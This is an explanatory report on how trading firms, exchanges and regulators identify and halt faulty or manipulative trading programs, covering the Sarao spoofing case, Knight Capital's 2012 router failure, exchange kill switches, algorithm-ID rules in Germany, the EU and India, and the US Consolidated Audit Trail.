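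According to the CFTC, Sarao used the program on at least 442 trading days between 2010 and 2014, through four successive brokers. The FBI agent swore the criminal complaint in February 2015. The CFTC filed its civil case on 17 April and kept it sealed until his arrest on 21 April, almost five years after the crash (CFTC, 2015). He had traded E-minis as recently as 6 April. The law firm Hagens Berman, which benefits from the publicity, says that a whistleblower it represented prompted both cases. In November 2016 Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud. He also admitted the CFTC's allegations in a proposed settlement (CFTC, 2016). FindKnowDo's *CFTC Proposes Consent Order to Resolve Price Manipulation and Spoofing Case* puts the financial penalties at more than $38 million, in addition to a permanent trading ban.

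### How much Sarao's orders contributed

The authorities alleged that Sarao contributed to the Flash Crash by making sellers appear to outnumber buyers. They never alleged that he caused it alone. His orders made up 20 to 29% of the sell side of the order book, and the E-mini fell about 3.6% while they were in place. An academic expert who reviewed his trading for the investigators found that the price typically fell while the program was on and rebounded once he switched it off.

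The timing on 6 May fits the expert's account less well. Sarao cancelled the stacked orders at 2:40:12, and the steepest fall began about a minute later, when on that account the price should have been rebounding. He had also run the program for 254 minutes on 5 May, almost as long as the 265 minutes on 6 May, and the market did not crash that day.

Some evidence supports the prosecution's case. His orders were larger on 6 May, and buyers were scarcer. He was also flashing a second set of large sell orders, entered by hand, until 2:45. He could have helped drive buyers away before the fund's program started at 2:32, in which case the damage would have outlasted his orders.

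Some of the disagreement comes from measuring the market differently. The Department of Justice notes that by 2:40 Sarao's orders were nearly as large as all the buy orders at the ten best prices, which it treats as the whole buy side of the order book. Berman counted orders at every price and found about 15,000 contracts of buying interest at that moment, roughly four times the size of Sarao's orders. The narrower measure is reasonable for judging deception, because traders react to what they can see, but it makes his orders look much larger relative to the market than they were.

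The allegation Sarao admitted does not specify how much he contributed to the crash. He probably made a fragile market somewhat worse. His conduct would have justified cutting him off at 1 p.m., whatever its effect on the crash, and doing so would have removed a large block of false offers. The fund would still have started selling its 75,000 contracts an hour and a half later.

### Knight Capital's eighth server

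Knight Capital, a brokerage in New Jersey, handled about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its systems, a router, split each customer's "parent" order into smaller "child" orders for the exchanges. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes in detail how the router failed.

The router still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the code that signalled to Power Peg that a parent order was complete, and did not retest Power Peg. In July 2012 its technicians installed new software for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on 1 August. The new software was supposed to replace Power Peg and reused its on-off setting. One technician forgot to copy the new software to the last of the router's eight servers, and nobody checked.

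When the market opened at 9:30 a.m. on 1 August, seven servers worked correctly. On the eighth, the setting switched on the old function, which kept sending child orders because it no longer detected when the parent orders were complete. The router turned 212 customer orders into millions of child orders in about 45 minutes, resulting in more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it did not have. It lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

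Knight's trading also harmed other people. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading and the price moved by more than 10%. The effect on prices was much smaller in many others, so a trading pause triggered by price alone would probably have missed much of the problem.

Knight was sending the orders through its own connections to the market, so nobody had to search for the firm. Its senior staff saw an unusually large position building up at the opening. But the position was in an internal account that collected unmatched trades from several sources, so they could not quickly tell which system was producing it. Their main monitoring screen gave no automatic alerts, did not show the limits it was supposed to help them watch, and fell behind when trading was heavy.

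The staff then tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven servers where it was working, presumably because it was the most recent change. This left the old function on those servers too, and more customer orders triggered it, spreading the fault from one server to all eight. Knight had identified the right firm and router but guessed wrong about the component.

Between 8:01 a.m. and the market's opening, one of Knight's systems sent a group of employees 97 automated e-mails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". These could have helped employees find the fault, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and employees generally didn't read them when they arrived. Nobody used them to diagnose the fault after the opening either.

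Knight could have stopped the orders without knowing which server was at fault by disconnecting the whole router, which carried a little over 1% of US share trading. Customers would have had to wait or use another broker, a minor harm compared with losing $10 million a minute. But Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it malfunctioned, and the SEC concluded that Knight's technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. An automatic check could also have shut the router down without any diagnosis, by comparing the two hundred orders entering it with the millions leaving it.

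The hotel chain in the marketplace example would face the same choice if it got a call about disinfectant and could not tell which of its 25 agents was buying it. Disconnecting all 25 for ten minutes would interrupt 24 that were working properly. Restarting or reconfiguring agents one by one, by guesswork, could cost €60,000 a minute and might set off other agents.

### Stopping a trader and punishing one

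The three sources of trouble became known at very different speeds, and no exchange or regulator stepped in to stop any one of them individually while it was doing the damage.

| | The fund, 2010 | Sarao, 2010 | Knight, 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone outside could name the trader or firm | Within 12 days | Before the crash | At once |
| Someone knew which program was responsible | By October 2010 | March 2010 | Too late to guide the repair |
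| Regulators published an account of its role | After almost 5 months | After almost 5 years | After 14 months |
| What ended the activity that day | The order was complete | Sarao switched the program off | Knight stopped sending orders |

Nobody tried a targeted halt from outside, so these cases don't show how well one would have worked or how many innocent traders it would have stopped. They are also a biased sample, because both became famous for going badly. A faulty program that a broker cuts off after three seconds rarely leads to a detailed public order from the SEC. Neither case involved a trader whom nobody could identify, so they are a weak guide to agents that have no account or broker.

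The two cases give some idea of why punishment took so much longer than stopping the trading would have. To prove spoofing, the authorities had to show that Sarao never meant his orders to be filled. They relied on e-mails from June 2009 in which he asked for a "cancel if close" function, a broker's records of the software he had used for each order, and analysis of hundreds of trading days. The SEC likewise had to review years of Knight's procedures before it fined the firm $12 million, in its first case under the rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their market access (SEC, 2013).

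The exchange could have used much simpler facts if it had only wanted to slow Sarao down. On the 12 days the CFTC examined most closely, his stacked orders averaged 504 contracts, against 7 for other traders. His program changed each order about 161 times, while other traders changed theirs less than once on average. He cancelled more than 99% of them without a trade, compared with under 49% for orders of similar size from everyone else. All of this was in the exchange's order messages, next to his Tag 50 ID. It would have justified a call to his broker or a limit on how often he could change an order. If the exchange had misjudged him, it could have lifted the limit the same afternoon.

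## From 2010: kill switches and identifiers for individual trading algorithms

No exchange or regulator cut off an individual trader during the failures of 2010 and 2012. On American share exchanges, the broker would often have been better placed to do so, but in 2010 some brokers could not see the orders. An exchange identifies each member by a market participant identifier (MPID), a code that accompanies the member's orders. Brokers let hedge funds and other fast customers trade under the broker's own MPID, and some of those customers sent orders straight to the exchange without any checks along the way, which traders called "naked" access. According to the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), the broker was legally responsible for all trading under its MPID, but could be unaware of it and unable to control it.

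The SEC ended naked access with the Market Access Rule, adopted in November 2010. Any broker with direct access to an exchange must now run automatic checks before an order reaches it. The broker must refuse orders that would take a customer past a credit limit, whose price or size looks wrong, or that seem to repeat earlier ones. It must also keep out people and accounts it has not authorised.

The credit limit counts each order when the customer enters it, whether or not it later leads to a trade. In the SEC's illustration, a faulty program sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, and nobody notices for two minutes. In that time it sends 120,000 orders worth $720 million. Each order is worth $6,000, so a broker with a $1 million limit for this customer would have refused the 167th order, about a sixth of a second after the fault began.

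This limit works without anyone having to diagnose the fault. But it applies to the customer as a whole, so it also stops all the customer's other programs. A tight limit can also stop a customer who has done nothing wrong. For example, the SEC allows a broker to split a $1 million limit into $200,000 at each of five exchanges, but the broker may not then raise the limit at one exchange because the customer has used little of it at another. The rule was already in force when Knight Capital's router failed in August 2012, so a legal duty to have such limits does not guarantee that they work.

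### What each kill switch cuts

The Market Access Rule is about refusing new orders. A kill switch usually also cancels orders already waiting in the market. Nasdaq introduced a free, optional one in March 2014, which an SEC (2014) notice describes. A firm sets a daily limit on the net value of completed trades for each of its MPIDs. Nasdaq e-mails the firm when it reaches 50, 75, 85, 90 and 95% of the limit. Once the firm exceeds the limit, Nasdaq disables the MPID's connections and cancels its open orders.

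Trading desks that share an MPID also share the limit, and Nasdaq cuts them off together. In 2025 the New York Stock Exchange stopped floor brokers from setting risk controls when they trade under another member's MPID, so that only that member could set them, according to a later filing with the SEC.

Before a program can resume trading, a person at the firm has to contact Nasdaq's staff and explain why the switch was triggered and why it is safe to trade again.

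CME Group, which runs the CME and three sister exchanges, offers more selective blocking. CME Group's *Enforcing Kill Switch* describes how to block one of a trading firm's connections, the whole trading firm, or the clearing firm that guarantees its trades, along with every other trading firm it guarantees. Blocking new orders takes less than a second, according to CME Group's *Kill Switch*, although cancelling existing orders can take longer. CME Group's *Risk Management Services* lists a separate tool that lets a clearing firm block a single account.

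On Cboe's futures exchange, firms can cancel existing orders more selectively than they can block new ones. Cboe's *Cancel Orders (Kill Switch)* lets a firm cancel orders by port, product or clearing account. According to Cboe's *Kill Switch Control*, a firm that wants to keep out new orders has to block everything under one executing firm ID in futures, options or both.

| Tool | What it cuts | Who or what triggers it | What it can leave in the market |
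|---|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq kill switch | One MPID | The firm's own limit | Some orders for opening and closing auctions |
| CME kill switch | One connection, trading firm or clearing firm | The trading firm, the clearing firm or CME | Quotes that a firm entered in bulk |
| CME account block | One account | The clearing firm | Open orders, unless the clearing firm cancels them too |
| CME port closure | One session, or a range of internet addresses | CME staff | Open orders, unless cancel-on-disconnect is on |
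| CME cancel-on-disconnect | A registered pair of session and trader ID | A lost connection | Orders meant to last beyond the day |
| Cboe futures kill switch | One executing firm ID and product type | The trading firm or its clearing firm | Open orders, unless the user chooses to cancel them |

None of these tools blocks an algorithm directly. A firm can have CME block one program almost immediately if each program has its own connection, but if ten programs share a connection, blocking it stops all ten. The hotel chain in the marketplace example had the same problem with its shared access key.

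Cancel-on-disconnect protects a trader whose program has lost contact with the market. As CME Group's *Cancel on Disconnect* explains, the exchange and the client's system regularly send each other short messages. If CME receives nothing for longer than an agreed interval, it sends a test message. If it still receives nothing after another interval, it closes the connection and cancels the orders. This mechanism does not stop a program that is still connected and sending bad orders.

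CME Group's *About the Global Command Center (GCC)* says that exchange staff watch trading continuously and will close a disruptive session if nobody corrects it promptly. The firm then pays $1,000 per session, up to $10,000 per event. Even after the session closes, the firm's open orders stay in the market and can still trade unless cancel-on-disconnect is on.

CME has used this power on a single firm. National Law Review's *CME Group Warns Market Participants to Supervise Automated Trading Systems* describes how a programming error made one firm's system ask the exchange to resend earlier messages more than 27,000 times in a day, until the exchange cut it off. The firm paid a $125,000 fine. The sender was easy to identify because a flood of messages can be traced to the connection it arrives on. It is much harder to work out which seller is moving a price, as in the Flash Crash.

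### Germany puts a number on the program

Germany was early in requiring traders to identify the program behind each order. Its parliament passed the High-Frequency Trading Act on 28 February 2013, according to *High-frequency trading* (2013), a notice from the German financial regulator, BaFin. *Algo Flagging* (2014), guidance from the derivatives exchange Eurex to its members, explains the reasons from the viewpoint of the staff who monitor the market. They had previously been able to hold one trader responsible for a trade. With algorithmic trading, the knowledge behind a trade was spread across a firm's employees, who were reluctant to explain their strategies, and a program's decision was often impossible to reproduce afterwards.

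Since 1 April 2014, members have had to attach a number to every order that an algorithm creates, changes or deletes. The duty applies if software automatically sets any one of seven things:

- the instrument,
- whether to buy or sell,
- the size,
- the order type,
- the price limit,
- the trading venue,
- the moment of sending.

The number stands for the whole "decision path", the sequence of instructions that led to the order. Eurex gives the example of a program with five instructions that can pass an order among themselves. An order that goes through all five in turn might be numbered 12345, and one that goes through the fifth, then the third, fourth and first might be numbered 5341. If the program can use any of the five in any order, at most once each, there are 5 + 20 + 60 + 120 + 120 = 325 possible paths, and each is a different algorithm under the rule. A firm can number them all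 in advance, or let its software assign a number whenever a new path occurs and store the details in a database.

Firms did not welcome the German rule. Shortly before the deadline, Parsons reported in *Algo flagging looms large in Germany* that many futures firms still did not know about it. FinTech Futures' *Algo tagging* accepted that marking an order as machine-made was reasonable, since that alone can help explain strange trading, but questioned whether the German scheme went too far.

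The exchange can learn little from the number without the firm's explanation, so the Act also gives authorities the right to ask for one. According to slides on the Act from the CFTC (2013) website, BaFin, the exchange supervisors and the exchanges' surveillance offices may demand information including a firm's trading strategies, parameters and limits. An exchange supervisor may also prohibit an algorithmic strategy outright, according to a legal summary on Mondaq. This power can be used to halt a specific program, but a supervisor who first has to ask what the program does is unlikely to stop it within seconds.

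### The EU's kill function

MiFID II, the package of EU rules behind "No LEI, no trade", places the most precise kill switch within the trading firm itself. Article 12 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires a firm to be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, at any or all of the venues it uses. The firm must also be able to identify which algorithm and which trader, trading desk or client is responsible for each order.

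Together, these two duties let a firm stop one algorithm without halting all its trading, because the firm can pick out that algorithm's orders and cancel them. When a firm asked whether it had to connect all its systems to a single button, ESMA (2017) replied that the rule did not require this. A bank with separate systems for shares and bonds may therefore need two people to cancel all its orders, one on each system.

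Article 12 covers only cancelling orders. A program that is still running could replace its cancelled orders within milliseconds, so the firm also has to shut it down or block its connection.

A companion measure, Delegated Regulation 2017/580, requires the trading venue to keep records of each order, including the member that sent it, the client, the person or algorithm within the member that made the investment decision, and the one that handled the execution. The algorithm fields cover only the member's own programs, so if a client's program made the decision, the record identifies the client but not the program.

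### One order, from program to exchange

Suppose a fund's program sends an order to sell Eurex futures through a broker, and both firms are members of the exchange. The fund chooses the program's number, say 123, and keeps the description of what the program does. The order carries the number in a field that the exchange's system stores.

The number's usefulness depends on what the broker does with the order. Under Eurex's guidance, a broker that forwards the order unchanged must pass on 123 or a unique translation of it. But if the broker's own software changes any of the seven things, for instance by splitting the order into smaller pieces, the broker must send its own number, say 456, and adding 123 is optional. The exchange may then see only the program that split the order, not the one that decided to sell. If thirty clients use the same splitting program, all thirty trade under 456.

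The member has to enter the number with each order and again with each change or deletion, so the exchange's surveillance staff can read it as soon as the order arrives. They can see that 4,000 strange orders all carry 456, but to learn what 456 is, they have to call the broker, who may have to call the fund.

The fund can then switch off its program, and the broker can cut off the fund. An exchange with switches like those at Nasdaq, CME and Cboe would have to block a connection, an account or a firm, because none of those switches works by algorithm number. It could presumably build one that does, but the firm chooses the numbers and could continue trading under a different one, such as 457. Blocking the connection would work even if the firm lied about which algorithm was trading.

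The number also identifies a set of instructions rather than a running copy of them. If a firm runs the same program on five servers and one has a hardware fault, all five send the same number.

### When a changed program needs a new number

Trading firms change their programs constantly, so any scheme that names programs needs a rule for when an altered program becomes a new one. The German answer is that an algorithm is different if someone has changed one or more of its instructions and it behaves differently as a result. Eurex illustrates this with several cases:

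- A program can spread a large order either evenly over time or in line with trading volume. These are two algorithms, with two numbers.
- A firm switches to another supplier for the same market news. The program keeps its number.
- A program bases its prices on a share's home market while that market is open and on futures when it is closed. It needs two numbers.
- A firm runs two unrelated strategies in a system called "my trading" and gives everything one number. This breaks the rule.

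The test is sensible, but it relies on the firm's own view of whether behaviour has changed, and firms have reasons to err in either direction. Keeping a single number for years is convenient and hides every revision. A firm that changes its program's logic every night and follows the rule strictly would use about 250 numbers a year, and the exchange's staff would have no history to compare any of them with. The test is also hard to apply to programs that learn, because their behaviour can change while their instructions stay the same.

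The EU uses a similar threshold for testing. In the British version of the regulation, the FCA's *Chapter II Resilience of Trading Systems* (2017), a firm must establish methods for developing and testing algorithms before it deploys one or makes a "substantial update" to one. The firm also has to judge which updates are substantial.

An algorithm's number is also more or less useful depending on where it is set. If the old and new versions of Knight Capital's router software had each had their own number in the code, the bad orders would have carried the old version's number, giving staff an excellent clue to the fault. A single number set for the whole router would not have distinguished the bad orders from the good ones.

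### CME identifies the person on duty

CME identifies whoever runs a trading program, so it doesn't have to decide when a changed program counts as a new one. It does this with the operator ID, the same "Tag 50" code that linked Sarao to his orders. According to CME Group's *CME Globex Operator ID Requirements* (2020), a clearing firm usually issues the ID, either to one person or to a team that runs an automated system together. Each order must also show whether a person or a machine generated it (CME Group, 2019).

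The ID is tied to the people operating a system. When a new shift takes over an automated system, the system's orders must carry the new shift's ID, so a program that runs around the clock might appear under three IDs in a day even if its code doesn't change. One person may also run any number of systems under a single ID, provided that the person can monitor them all. A person may hold several IDs, so a firm could give each program its own, but CME doesn't require it.

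This means the operator ID is of little help in identifying the program at fault, but it is a good way to find out whom to call, information the LEI record lacks. Other traders cannot see the ID. If CME's investigators ask, the clearing firm must immediately name the person or team behind it. Accounts that pool several customers whom the clearing firm doesn't know by name can add a step, because the firm may have to get the answer from the account's holder.

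It is hard to know how often the codes are wrong, because an order with the wrong operator ID still trades normally and the error may go unnoticed until someone has to use the ID. Most of the public evidence comes from fines, which don't show how common errors are. Waitz, the director of regulatory affairs at the market surveillance software company Eventus, reports that American futures exchanges have imposed fines of up to $500,000 for violations of these rules. According to its advisory, CME checks for missing registrations, operators whom nobody can identify, people using an ID improperly, and orders wrongly marked as human or machine. A shared ID is probably the most damaging of these problems for a targeted halt, because a call about it may reach someone who has never seen the program.

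### Regulation AT, proposed and withdrawn

The CFTC once planned to go much further with Regulation Automated Trading (Regulation AT), which it proposed in December 2015 and revised in November 2016. The rule would have required firms that trade by algorithm with their own money to register, according to Morgan Lewis' *Farewell Reg AT, Hello Electronic Trading Principles* (2020). Registered firms would have had to hand over their source code without a subpoena, and exchanges, brokers and others would have had to adopt specified types of risk control, according to the CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020).

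The CFTC had assumed that automated trading carried risks that other electronic trading did not. Registration would have given it direct authority over firms that traded only as customers of other firms. Access to source code might also have made it easier to show what a program like Sarao's was for.

The industry objected most strongly to the proposal's requirements on registration and source code. JD Supra's *CFTC Withdraws Regulation AT and Proposes New Electronic Trading Risk Principles* calls them the proposal's most serious flaws. Futures businesses usually have to register because they hold customers' money, which these firms did not, and a trading firm's source code is its most valuable secret. Many in the industry also thought the required risk controls were too detailed.

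FIA's *CFTC withdraws Reg AT, advances supplemental electronic trading proposal* (2020) reports that the commissioners voted 3–2 on 25 June 2020 to withdraw Regulation AT. They voted 4–1 to propose three general principles instead, which would require exchanges to guard against disruption from electronic trading. Commissioner Rostin Behnam dissented from the new proposal. According to Mayer Brown's *CFTC Proposes New Risk Principles for Electronic Trading* (2020), he asked whether the principles differed materially from existing practice and warned that the lack of definitions could cause confusion.

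The loss of the source code provision probably mattered little for stopping a running program. Knight had all the source code for its own router and still could not find the fault in 45 minutes. Registration might have helped more by giving the regulator a firm to call directly, but the exchange could already reach that firm through its broker.

### India's exchanges issue the number themselves

In February 2025 India's securities regulator, SEBI, published *Safer participation of retail investors in Algorithmic trading* (2025), which set out rules for private investors who trade by algorithm and has the exchange choose each algorithm's number. According to *SEBI Algo Trading Rules*, a guide from the Indian broker Angel One, the exchange must approve an algorithm before anyone uses it, and every order the algorithm generates must then carry the ID the exchange gave it.

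This removes some of the weaknesses of the German scheme. When an order causes a problem, the exchange can look up an existing registration. Two software suppliers also cannot both call their program 123, a clash that Eurex had to solve with a second code. The drawback is that algorithms have to wait for approval. SEBI also distinguishes "white-box" algorithms, whose logic the user can see, from "black-box" ones, whose logic is hidden, and sets different registration and disclosure duties for each.

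SEBI moved the start of the rules from August to October 2025. SEBI (2025) then gave brokers that were not ready a series of deadlines, because most of them needed more time to change their systems. Those that missed the deadlines could not take on new private clients for this kind of trading from 5 January 2026. The rules have applied to all brokers since 1 April 2026.

People who write programs for their own use have lighter duties if they send fewer than ten orders a second. Sahi's *SEBI Algo Trading Rules 2026*, another broker's guide, tells them to make sure their access key works only from a fixed internet address. A fixed address gives the broker something lasting to block, and a stolen key won't work from anywhere else. The disinfectant agent would fall well below the threshold at two orders a second. A broker could stop it by blocking its key and address, which would also stop anything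 else its owner ran on them.

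## From 2012: the Consolidated Audit Trail records US stock and options orders

The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) is a US database that records orders in listed stocks, listed options and over-the-counter stocks, from the moment a customer places an order until it is filled or cancelled. Regulators can use its identifiers to follow one customer across many brokers. An exchange's kill switch, such as Nasdaq's or the CME's, can't do this, because it acts on one exchange or group of exchanges, whose staff see only the orders that reach them. However, regulators get the complete CAT record days after the trading.

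### Blue sheets and the Order Audit Trail System

For several decades, the SEC and the exchanges collected trading records by sending brokers a questionnaire printed on blue paper. These "blue sheets" became electronic in the late 1980s, and regulators still use them. According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), a request for public comment, a regulator names a security and a period, and brokers have ten business days to list the trades of every account that bought or sold it. For each customer trade, the list includes the customer's name, address and taxpayer number.

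Blue sheets cover only completed trades, so a person who used Sarao's method on shares and cancelled nearly all the large orders would hardly appear in them.

The Order Audit Trail System also recorded orders. It resulted from a 1996 settlement between the SEC and the brokers' self-regulatory body, now the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). It first covered shares listed on Nasdaq and later all listed and over-the-counter stocks. The options exchanges built a separate system after their own settlement in 2000.

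Combining these sources was slow and prone to error. Suppose a broker's file shows an order to sell 600 shares at 10:02:11, and an exchange's file shows five such orders in the same second. Unless the files share an order number, nobody can be sure which of the five came from that broker. After the Flash Crash, SEC staff needed three months to combine the stock data.

The SEC proposed a single trail on 26 May 2010, twenty days after the crash, according to the timeline in its *Rule 613 (Consolidated Audit Trail)*. It wanted to reconstruct market events and investigate manipulation more efficiently. The proposal, *Consolidated Audit Trail* (2010), also notes that investigators who act quickly enough may be able to freeze and recover illegal profits. Investigators can take a few days to freeze profits, but that is too slow for stopping a faulty program.

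The SEC adopted Rule 613 in July 2012. It required the exchanges and FINRA to design a database together and submit a plan, which the SEC approved in November 2016. The exchanges and FINRA declared the CAT fully in place on 15 July 2024. FINRA had already shut down the Order Audit Trail System in September 2021, once the CAT's data were good enough to replace it.

### One order on two exchanges

Every exchange, and every broker that belongs to an exchange or to FINRA, must report when it receives, creates, sends on, changes, cancels or fills an order. The reports include the order's terms, such as price, size and whether it is to buy or sell. When one firm passes an order to another, both generally report it. FINRA CAT, a FINRA subsidiary, collects and links the reports.

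Suppose Dana Cole, a private investor, has written a trading program and connected it to accounts at two brokers, North and South. On a Monday morning the program sends North an order to buy 1,000 shares of a company at no more than $20 each. North's software sends 600 to Exchange A and 400 to Exchange B. Exchange A fills all 600. Exchange B fills 100, and the program cancels the remaining 300. The order numbers below are invented, and real reports contain many more fields.

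| What happens | Who reports it | Order number in the report | Earlier number it links to |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program orders 1,000 shares | North | N1, with account code F7 | None |
| North sends 600 to Exchange A | North | N1-A | N1 |
| Exchange A receives the 600 | Exchange A | A50 | N1-A |
| Exchange A fills the 600 | Exchange A | A50 | N1-A |
| North sends 400 to Exchange B | North | N1-B | N1 |
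| Exchange B receives the 400 | Exchange B | B93 | N1-B |
| Exchange B fills 100 | Exchange B | B93 | N1-B |
| The program cancels the other 300 | North and Exchange B | N1-B and B93 | N1 and N1-B |

The plan calls this a "daisy chain". Each firm uses its own order numbers and needs to share them only with the firm before or after it. FINRA CAT's software follows the links from A50 to N1-A to N1, does the same from B93, and gives all the reports a single CAT-Order-ID, such as C9001. An investigator who starts with the 100 shares on Exchange B can then find the original order, the 600 shares on Exchange A and the cancellation.

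The account code F7 is a Firm Designated ID, which North uses for this account whenever it reports to the CAT. It must not be the customer's real account number. South uses an unrelated code, say F2, for Cole's account there, so nobody could tell from the two codes alone that one person owns both accounts.

A third identifier, the CAT Customer ID (CCID), links Cole's accounts at the two brokers. North's software transforms Cole's Social Security number into an intermediate value and sends only that value to an isolated database, which transforms it again to produce the CCID. South does the same. Because both brokers start from the same Social Security number, both accounts get the same CCID, say K42. A regulator who looks up K42 will find F7 and F2, and can use them to find all of Cole's orders at both brokers.

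None of these identifiers names a program. If Cole ran a second program through the account at North, its orders would also lead to F7 and K42, as would any order Cole typed by hand.

### What the large-trader ID adds

Anyone who trades at least 2 million shares or $20 million of listed securities in a day, or ten times as much in a month, must register with the SEC as a large trader. The SEC issues an identification number, which the trader must give to every broker it uses.

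The large-trader ID belongs to whoever makes the investment decisions, including decisions made through other people or companies that trader controls. A manager who invests for 50 clients may trade through accounts with 50 different CCIDs but needs only one large-trader ID. If the manager's program goes wrong, the large-trader ID is more useful than the CCIDs for finding the accounts at risk. It can also help connect two companies controlled by the same person, which can look unrelated in the LEI record.

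The system depends on traders registering themselves. Brokers must watch for customers who should have registered, but each broker sees only its own share of a customer's trading. The Financial Information Forum, whose members include brokers, exchanges and technology suppliers, told the SEC that this makes the monitoring ineffective. It suggested that the SEC add up each CCID's trades instead, which would reveal a customer who stays under the threshold at every broker but exceeds it overall.

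The CAT once included large-trader IDs, but a March 2026 SEC order allowed the exchanges to remove them. Regulators can still get the IDs from brokers through blue sheet requests.

### Where the chain breaks

Brokers often combine several customers' orders into one larger order before sending it to an exchange. Some brokers keep customer orders in one system and trade from another, with no direct link between the two. The SEC has excused them until January 2028 from reporting which customer orders went into which combined order. In those cases, an order on an exchange may be traceable only as far back as the broker's combined order.

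A foreign customer who shows a passport to one broker and a national identity card to another may receive two CCIDs, so a search for one would miss the trading recorded under the other.

The CAT also leaves out futures. It would have given investigators the share trading of 6 May 2010 in one place, but not the E-mini futures orders placed by the fund or by Sarao.

It would have been much more useful for Knight Capital, whose failure involved only shares. A CAT-Order-ID covers all the smaller orders that come from a larger one, so the more than 4 million trades would have been grouped into 212 chains, one for each customer order, averaging almost 19,000 trades each. Anyone looking at the linked data would have seen that the router kept sending orders after the customers' orders were complete. However, the chains would not have shown which of the router's eight servers was at fault, and they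 would have arrived far too late to stop the trading.

### From Monday's order to the following Tuesday

The CAT works to a fixed timetable, which counts trading days from the day of the order. These are the deadlines for Cole's Monday order, in Eastern Time, as the SEC listed them in April 2026:

| Deadline | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| Tuesday, 8 a.m. | Brokers and exchanges report Monday's events |
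| Tuesday, noon | FINRA CAT checks the reports and tells firms about errors |
| Wednesday, 8 a.m. | Regulators can see the reports, not yet linked |
| Thursday, 8 a.m. | Firms send in corrections |
| The following Tuesday, 8 a.m. | Regulators can see the corrected and linked reports |

In the past, FINRA CAT also had to link the reports by noon on the first Tuesday and give each order an interim CAT-Order-ID. This first version of the data still contained errors, but it let regulators follow an order from broker to exchange the next day.

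In September 2025, to save money, the SEC waived the noon deadline for linking. In its order of 27 March 2026, the SEC (2026) wrote the waiver into the plan and ended the routine production of interim order IDs. Regulators still get the separate reports on Wednesday and can try to link them themselves, but they may have to wait until the eighth day for FINRA CAT to do it.

Under the current timetable, linked data on Knight's 45 minutes of runaway trading on Wednesday 1 August 2012 would have been due on Thursday 9 August.

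For an investigation, eight days is still a large improvement over three months in 2010. The extra week probably matters little for most of the purposes the SEC gave in 2012, such as reconstructing a crash or proving manipulation.

The same March order also lets the exchanges delete CAT data after three years, which may do more harm to slow investigations. The CFTC filed its case against Sarao almost five years after the Flash Crash. In an equally slow case about shares, the orders could be gone from the CAT unless investigators had saved a copy. Brokers must keep some trading records for six years, and regulators can request those through the blue sheets. But the blue sheets leave out cancelled orders, which are the main evidence of spoofing.

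### 154 trillion events a year

In 2016 the plan forecast about 58 billion records a day, or 14.6 trillion a year. The SEC estimated that running the system would cost about $55.8 million a year. In 2024 the CAT took in 154 trillion events, more than ten times the forecast volume.

Much of the growth came from automated quotes in options. SEC staff calculated that the median daily number of quotes on the public options feed rose from 8.8 billion in January 2017 to 243.8 billion in March 2025. Options market makers continually update prices on a very large number of contracts, and most of these quotes never lead to a trade.

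The exchanges and FINRA initially budgeted over $248 million for 2025, more than four times the 2016 estimate. They lowered that to $228 million in May and $188 million in November. The November budget included about $122 million for cloud computing and $54 million for FINRA CAT's fees and expenses. The budget for 2026 is about $156 million, nearly three times the 2016 estimate.

The system became more efficient as it grew, with cloud fees falling from $1.25 per million events in 2022 to 88 cents in 2024. Total cloud fees were almost unchanged, at $136 million in 2022, when the CAT took in 109 trillion events, and $135 million in 2024. The total is high because there are so many orders, though each is cheap to record.

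Most of the savings since then have come from cutting back data processing, storage and search functions. In December 2024 the SEC relaxed the rules for processing and storing options market makers' quotes, which FINRA CAT no longer has to link into chains. The exchanges estimated that the measures in the March 2026 order would save another $55 million to $73 million a year. The order ended interim order IDs, shortened how long data is stored, and cut back both the reprocessing of late reports and an online search tool for regulators.

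### Taking out the names

The original plan would have put customers' names, addresses, birth dates and Social Security numbers in the CAT. The American Securities Association, a securities industry trade group that has led the opposition, argued that collecting personal information violated the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which limits government searches. Its president called the CAT "a honeypot of sensitive investor information" and warned of government surveillance and foreign hackers, according to *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs* (Randall, 2026).

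The SEC gave way in three steps:

- In March 2020 it let the exchanges leave out individuals' Social Security numbers, full birth dates and account numbers, which is why brokers now transform the numbers before sending them.
- In February 2025, less than seven months after the CAT was complete, it did the same for the names, addresses and birth years of Americans.
- In January 2026 it made both changes permanent, extended them to foreigners, companies and authorised traders, and let the exchanges delete what they had already collected.

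A regulator who looks up Cole's order today will therefore find C9001, F7 and K42, but not Cole's name. To get the name, the regulator has to ask North who owns account F7. The blue sheets are little help because they contain neither Firm Designated IDs nor CCIDs. If the regulator waited for the linked data and North then took the ten business days allowed for a blue sheet request, the name would arrive more than three weeks after the trade.

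Regulators say they still need names for examinations and enforcement. In a June 2026 letter to the SEC, FINRA (2026) calls the CAT's role in oversight and market integrity essential. But FINRA may not have wanted the names in the CAT itself. Its chief executive, Robert Cook, had argued in January 2025 that the CAT should stop collecting personal information about private investors.

Regulators have been more reluctant to give up the CCID. The New York Stock Exchange told the SEC in 2025 that its exchanges needed the CCID for their regulatory work. That December the exchanges jointly asked for comments on abolishing it to save money, but did not formally propose doing so. Industry groups had warned the exchanges that without it brokers would face many more requests for information. Regulators need names for the few customers under investigation, but they need some way to group orders by customer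 before they know whom to investigate.

Removing the names may not have made personal data safer overall. The Financial Information Forum says brokers' responses to a single blue sheet request may contain tens or hundreds of thousands of unencrypted Social Security numbers, linked to particular trades. The Forum wants to replace the blue sheets, so it has a reason to stress their faults. But if its description is right, regulators now rely more on the blue sheets even though they are less secure than the audit trail.

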